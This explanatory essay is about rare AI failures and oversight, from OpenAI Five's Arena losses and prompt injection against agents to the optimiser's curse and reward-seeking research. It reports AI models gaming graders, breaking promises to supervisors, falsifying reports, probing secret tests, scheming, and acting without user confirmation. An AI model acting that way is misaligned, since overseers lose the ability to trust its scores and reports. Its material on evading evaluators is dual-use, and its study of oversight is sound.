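OpenAI Five was a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. It learned mostly through self-play. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) acknowledges that such a win does not show that a program can handle everything the public might try. So from 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against it in an event called the Arena, which it announced as a test of how far people could exploit the program (OpenAI, 2019).

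In August 2017, OpenAI's earlier bot, which played one-against-one Dota 2, beat the top player Sumail 6–0, and Sumail called it unbeatable. OpenAI then invited people at a tournament to beat it by any means. Players found three kinds of exploit over more than 1,000 games, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017). In one, the player lured the game's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map until the bot's defensive tower fell.

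The newer program did much better, winning 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams. The win rate is slightly inflated because 3,140 of the wins were games the humans abandoned, sometimes before play had properly begun. Excluding those, it lost about 1% of its games.

The losses were unevenly distributed. One team won ten of the 42 games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at most four of them can have won more than once. (Engadget also credits three other teams with three wins in a row, which is slightly more than these totals allow.)

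The ten wins came in a row. If every team had had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, the probability of a particular team winning ten in a row would have been about 1 in 2 × 10²². The average failure rate was clearly a poor guide to this team's chance of winning.

According to ONE Esports, the team won by spreading out across the map and attacking buildings while avoiding the group fights that OpenAI Five relied on. The players used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to escape when it came after them. OpenAI Five was also slow to defend its main building. Its learning was switched off during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a plan that had worked once could work again.

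The average team played only 2.3 games, too few to search for a flaw systematically. But together the teams tried thousands of approaches, and they could see which ones won and repeat them. Players also compared notes on Reddit and Discord. Everyone knew the event was a test and some players were certainly probing for flaws, so this was not purely ordinary use. Still, users of a popular product could find flaws in much the same way without its developer announcing a test.

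In a blog post the day after the OG match, Irpan (2019) predicted that the number of challengers would matter more than their skill, and that somebody would find a strategy the program couldn't handle. The result supports the second prediction better than the first. The first human win took 459 games and went to a professional team from Thailand. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the players who beat the program had an average rating of about 6,500. By OpenAI's figures from two years earlier, 58% of all players were rated below 3,000. Having many challengers evidently helped, but mainly by bringing in more strong players.

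It is less clear how much the players learned from each other. Only three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games. If each had won once, the program lost 0.3% of those games and 0.6% of later ones. Even if its loss rate never changed, it would lose three or fewer of the first 1,000 games about 15% of the time. No other team came close to ten wins, so the winning strategy apparently did not spread far in four days. It may have been too hard for most teams to carry out.

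Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that "the entire Internet" had tried to break OpenAI Five and found no easy exploits. He said this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future systems hard to subvert. The Arena was weak evidence for that, because it lasted one long weekend and pitted OpenAI Five against people, not against a program trained to defeat it. Players had used KataGo for three years before a trained adversary beat it almost every time.

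### What tips the balance

Attackers will search for a flaw only if they expect to gain enough from the failure to cover the cost of the search. If finding a trick costs $10,000 and it works 900 times, each success needs to bring in only about $11. An attacker who expects to use it once needs to make $10,000 from that use, and will probably look for an easier route of the kind Gilmer and colleagues describe.

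A trick matters more when it spreads, because people who copy it don't have to search for it themselves. Tricks that need only a short explanation are the most dangerous in this respect. The cyclic attack was simple enough for club players to use, while the strategy that beat OpenAI Five ten times seems not to have spread beyond one team. A developer can slow the spread by limiting attempts. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social network might ban people the first time they try to upload a prohibited image, which leaves them little chance to experiment.

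The harm of a single failure matters as much as the number of failures. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violation, but leave the result out of their overall reliability score. They worry that a good average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Attackers make this problem worse because they can choose which failure to cause. Accidental failures are often minor, such as a misnamed file, but few attackers would put effort into causing a minor failure.

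Finally, copies of one system can fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same software, and each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is one a day whether or not the copies fail independently. If they do, there will rarely be more than four failures in a day. If they all share one trigger, then on average no copy fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and every copy fails on the remaining day. An attacker with a trick that works on every copy can choose when that day comes.

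### A game-analysis tool

Nobody gains much from making an engine give bad advice in a game review, so failures that arise without an adversary should come first, especially the common ones. If people review a million games a year and the engine misjudges an opening that arises in one game in 200, it could mislead them 5,000 times. By Wu's estimate, dangerous cyclic groups would come up at most 1,000 times. All copies of a network give the same advice, so many players may learn the same bad move, but the harm is small.

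If the same engine plays ranked games or competes for prize money, its opponents do gain from its failures and can look up a published trick. For that use, the cyclic attack deserves attention before a slightly misjudged opening.

### A medical adviser

Patients want correct advice and have no reason to look for a flaw. But a wrong answer can kill someone, and the patient may be unable to tell that it is wrong. Ordinary failures, including quite rare ones, should therefore usually come first here too.

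Some people would gain from a wrong answer, for example if the adviser can approve prescriptions or insurance claims. Suppose the adviser gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 consultations, and 1,000 people use a trick that gets them an unjustified prescription 90% of the time. In a million consultations, there will be about 100 cases of dangerous advice and 900 unjustified prescriptions. If a case of dangerous advice is on average 20 times as harmful as an unjustified prescription, dangerous advice does more than twice as much damage in total. If the prescriptions are for drugs that often kill people, they could easily do more damage than the dangerous advice.

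Developers who give priority to ordinary failures should still look for them in advance, because a rare error may have hurt several patients by the time it shows up in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues note that nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures in advance for the same reason. A developer could search for realistic questions that produce dangerous answers, then estimate how often patients ask them. Describing the same symptoms in different words would be a good start, given how sensitive many agents are to phrasing. Because every clinic might be using the same model, the developer should also check whether a single error would affect all patients with a particular condition.

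### An autonomous software agent

An agent that writes and runs code is the hardest of the three cases, because both kinds of failure can be frequent and severe. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but is unacceptable for unchecked work if it fails unpredictably on the other 10%.

Attackers have plenty to gain from an agent with access to passwords, money or customer data, and they may not need to use the agent themselves. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file and waits for an agent to read them. One page can reach many agents with almost no extra effort, and copies of the same model are likely to react in similar ways. Rabanser and colleagues leave these attacks for future work, but note that a successful one could do unlimited harm.

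Suppose that agents carry out a million tasks, fail at 10% of them without being attacked, and do serious damage in one of every 1,000 failures. That makes 100 serious failures. If 1% of the tasks involve a page with hidden instructions, and the instructions work 90% of the time, attackers cause 9,000 failures and can try to make all of them serious. Ordinary failures are still far more common, but attacks cause most of the serious damage. If there were no hidden instructions, or they worked much less often, ordinary failures would be the greater concern.

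A company should therefore use ordinary failure rates to decide which tasks an agent may do without supervision, and the likely results of an attack to decide what the agent may access. Some protections work against both ordinary failures and attacks, such as separate software that requires a person's approval before the agent deletes a database or spends money. The agent itself should not be responsible for requesting approval, because it may fail to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, once made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user.

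## Which failures matter most for oversight?

Rare errors can become common even when nobody attacks a system. The people who oversee an AI system usually rely on an evaluator, such as a value network, a set of automatic tests or a human rater, to score its outputs. If they keep the outputs with the highest scores, they will tend to keep the ones that the evaluator overrates, so the selection works like an unintended search for the evaluator's blind spots.

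### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people pick the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is on average lower than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because an option can rank first by being good or by being overestimated.

Suppose an engine chooses among 100 moves of exactly equal value and judges each with an independent, bell-shaped error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the engine overrates its chosen move by about

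2.5 × 2 = 5 points

With only three moves, it would overrate its choice by 1.7 points, and with 10,000 moves by 7.7.

The engine loses nothing here, because all the moves are equally good. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision. The overestimate is also smaller when the options really differ in value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options, each estimated with a standard deviation of 1. The expected overestimate is 0.85 if the options are equal, 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart, and 0.21 if they are 2 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than first reported.

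A blind spot can also make the decision bad. Suppose we add a blunder that is 10 points worse than the 100 equal moves, and the engine overrates it by 18. The blunder then scores 8 points above the other moves' true value, while the highest-scoring of the others is typically about 5 points above it. The engine will choose the blunder more than 99% of the time.

Smith and Winkler suggest using Bayesian methods to pull each estimate back towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true values of moves vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors with one of 2, a move that scores 5 points above average is probably only

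5 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 1 point

better than average. This gives a more honest estimate, but it shrinks every score by the same factor and so leaves the blunder in first place. To avoid the blunder, the engine would need to know that this particular estimate was less reliable than the rest.

### How tree search selects for errors

An engine's tree search can exploit the engine's own value network in this way. The search spends most of its visits on moves that lead to highly rated positions, some of which the network overrates. It uses the same network to choose the opponent's replies, so a reply that would expose the error can get a low rating and few visits. This may be partly why KataGo helped its adversary build cyclic groups. It rated the resulting positions as winning, so its search did not steer away from them.

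The usual defence of tree search is that it averages many estimates. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, argues that the network's errors tend to cancel out as a result. Traditional chess programs assume best play by both sides and pass a single estimate back to the current position, which can carry the largest error with it. A user quoted in the forum thread *comparing minimax and averaging MCTS with alphabeta rollouts* objected that the paper doesn't really justify its claim about averaging. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) later gave the claim some support. It examined MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of how a game works, and found that in Go, averages over deeper trees had much smaller errors than single estimates.

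But averaging removes only errors that differ from position to position. If *N* estimates each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

If the error in each evaluation has a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the average over 1,600 visits has a standard deviation of 0.05 points when the errors are independent and 1.4 points when their correlation is 0.5. Nearly every position that KataGo examines in a cyclic game contains the same loop, so most of the errors are in the same direction. KataGo's search can partly correct them. When a deeper line shows that the network misjudged a local pattern, the search adjusts its estimates for that pattern elsewhere in the tree, but this requires some line to go deep enough to expose the mistake.

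More search can even make decisions worse. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) proved that this happens, even with a perfect evaluator, in artificial games where every inferior move loses. But the proof only covers searches that explore almost regardless of their estimates. At 1,600 visits, the constant that controls exploration would have to be above 16,000, in a formula where the estimates never exceed 1. They also found the effect in experiments under a wider range of conditions, but earlier researchers had not found it to be widespread in real games. KataGo lost less often to the cyclic attack when it had more visits, so extra search evidently did more good than harm there.

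### One bad output in 10,000

Selection matters for oversight because it changes how often people meet a rare error. Suppose an evaluator badly overrates one output in 10,000. A person who reads 100 outputs at random has a chance of

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

of finding one. If a developer instead generates 100,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the batch almost certainly contains a badly overrated output, and that output comes first.

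| Outputs generated for each one kept | Chance that the kept output is badly overrated |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

An overseer who tests the system before selection would correctly report a failure rate of one in 10,000, but users who receive the best of 1,000 outputs would encounter the failure almost one time in ten. The overseer therefore needs to sample the selected outputs.

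The table assumes that the outputs are independent and that a badly overrated one outscores every ordinary one. The second assumption is harder to meet in large batches. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 100,000 is about 4.4 standard deviations above average. An overrated output at only 3 standard deviations above average would score below about 135 ordinary ones and would almost never be selected. Selection therefore favours an evaluator's most extreme errors and may hide moderate ones.

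Overseers can also use high scores to find overrated outputs. A batch of 100,000 outputs should contain about ten that are badly overrated. If these ten have the highest scores, someone who reads the top 100 will see all of them, with no more work than reading 100 at random.

### Training against a grader

Reinforcement learning repeats the selection over many rounds, each making highly scored outputs more likely. GPT-4o's flattery grew in this way. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking and tests whether it increases during training.

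Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers a certain feature and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

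(rate of the feature when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the other party prefers it)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the opposing party's. The opposing party is needed because a model that learned only about the grader might assume users wanted the same thing and adopt the feature for their sake. The researchers did not simply state the preferences in a prompt, because models can recognise this as a test and choose the answer that looks good.

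The method was applied to four snapshots from one OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The first conflicts tested were over harmless points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model followed the grader's preference more often as training progressed. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, so the trend seems to be specific to graders.

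*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a further test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

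The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. The cheating model's average gap in one style test was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. But a model the researchers had trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. They blame that model's training, since the original version already favoured the grader.

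The rise in reward-seeking comes from a single training run, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if it found no gap in a new model, they could not tell whether the model was safe or the documents had failed.

The experiment measures how much the grader's wishes affect a model's behavior, not whether the model exploits the grader's mistakes. Højmark and colleagues cite other evidence that is closer to such exploitation. In some of their tests, o3 snapshots looked for the grader itself in up to a third of runs, for example by opening a grading script. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. These models searched for ways around their evaluators without being asked to.

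If a model aims for the grader's approval, a good score is weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues also worry that training against bad behaviour may only teach such a model what the grader rewards. In that case, overseers would do better to keep at least one evaluator out of training and selection, preferably one that makes different kinds of mistakes from the grader.

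### Low stakes and high stakes

An evaluator's rare mistakes matter more when people can't correct their effects in time. In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can never matter much, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to retrain it. In a high-stakes situation, even a single failure may be unacceptable.

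In the low-stakes case, developers don't need to anticipate every difficult situation. The system meets a new situation, does badly for a while, and improves once they retrain it on what happened. Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total cost, compared with a well-aligned system, within a constant multiple of

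ρ × k × √T

The bound per decision is ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system stays in use. If *k* is 1,000 and the constant is 1, the bound after a million decisions is ρ per decision, which is uninformative because no decision can do more damage than that. After ten billion decisions, it is ρ/100. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks, where Christiano expects roughly the same behaviour.

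His argument also assumes that the developers can score each decision correctly. In low-stakes settings, the blind spots that matter most are therefore those that occur often and those that the evaluator shares, because retraining on a wrong score will not correct a shared error. A rare blind spot that the evaluator recognises does little harm before somebody fixes it. Go engines, for example, are low-stakes systems. KataGo lost thousands of games to the cyclic attack without harming anyone, and Wu could add the positions to its training afterwards.

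In high-stakes settings, even rare blind spots are critical, including those that only selection or an attacker would reach. Suppose a system will make a million decisions, any of which could be catastrophic, and its overseers accept a 1% chance that at least one is. Its failure rate must then be below about one in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 million trials that resemble real use, with no failures.

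The distinction between low and high stakes is harder to apply than it looks. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's idea, calls the definition subtle and suggests a retraining delay of one to three months. With a one-month delay, a service answering a billion queries a day would repeat a one-in-a-million failure about 30,000 times before retraining, so even modest harms could add up to a large one.

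Christiano warns that a society with many safeguards might change only in small, low-stakes steps and still deteriorate badly if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing. Retraining would not help, since nobody would recognise the steps as mistakes. This is a strong reason to worry about an evaluator's blind spots even when no single decision is dangerous.

Overseers may also be wrong about which setting they are in. For example, the UK AI Security Institute took three days to notice that agents in its test were attacking real people. Christiano's low-stakes case requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources, and an agent with broad access might be able to do either.

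A later reviewer of Christiano's essay thinks existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem. OpenAI's quick reversal of the flattering GPT-4o update partly supports this. But users' ratings had favoured the flattery, and the late o3 snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it had read about its grader. Both cases suggest that finding a good evaluator is still difficult, and it may be harder than recovering from an evaluator's mistakes.

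### What overseers can check

Watching ordinary use is the most direct way to estimate how often a system fails, but only for failures that the reviewers can recognise. If they read 30,000 randomly chosen outputs, would notice half of all failures and find none, the failure rate is below about

3 / (0.5 × 30,000) = 1 in 5,000

with 95% confidence. If they would notice none, as with flattery that everyone enjoys, a clean record justifies no limit at all. It can help to look beyond the outputs. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model had written nothing about one.

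Collecting disagreements with experts can expose an error before it does harm, as Wu's collection of positions from professional games did for KataGo. Reviewers then have to work out who is right. Suppose experts disagree with a strong system in 50 of 1,000 cases and the system is right in 40 of them. The reviewers have to study all 50 to find the ten errors, and they will miss any error that the experts share. If the experts raise no valid objection, the system probably makes few mistakes that they could recognise in similar cases.

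In a few areas, a system's play can be checked against exact answers instead of expert judgment. *Analysing KataGo* reports that KataGo succeeded in only 90.8% of its matches against a perfect endgame solver. Haque (2021) measured Leela Chess Zero's errors in chess endgames with three to five pieces, using the policy network alone and with full search. A perfect record in such a test would be strong evidence that a system plays solved endgames well, but weak evidence about how it plays the rest of the game.

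Consistency checks need neither experts nor known answers, so researchers could test a chess engine on hundreds of thousands of positions. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong. If there are none, the system obeys the tested rule in those cases, but it may still be consistently wrong. For example, a network that overrates every cyclic group would pass a test that only rotates the board. An engine can also check itself by searching more deeply. A February 2026 update expanded KataGo's 9-by-9 opening books by about 70%, and the extra analysis resolved various blind spots without any opponent.

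A commissioned search is the best of these methods for finding rare failures that someone could trigger on purpose. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, built with Apollo Research, of whether models pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. The tests found behaviour consistent with this in leading models from several developers. These controlled tests don't measure how often users would encounter it.

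The value of a clean search depends on how good the search was, and overseers can measure that by planting flaws. Anthropic did something similar when it had four teams investigate a model that it had trained to exploit biases in its evaluators and hide that it was doing so. Suppose a team finds eight of ten planted flaws, and its overseers think there is a 50% chance that a new model contains a comparable flaw. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to

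(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

This is too generous if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones. A model may also behave better during the search if it recognises that it is being tested.

A remaining chance of 17% may be acceptable when people can correct errors as they appear, but not when a single failure would be catastrophic. None of these checks is likely to establish a failure rate as low as one in 100 million, so a high-stakes system also needs the same access limits and human approval requirements as an autonomous software agent.
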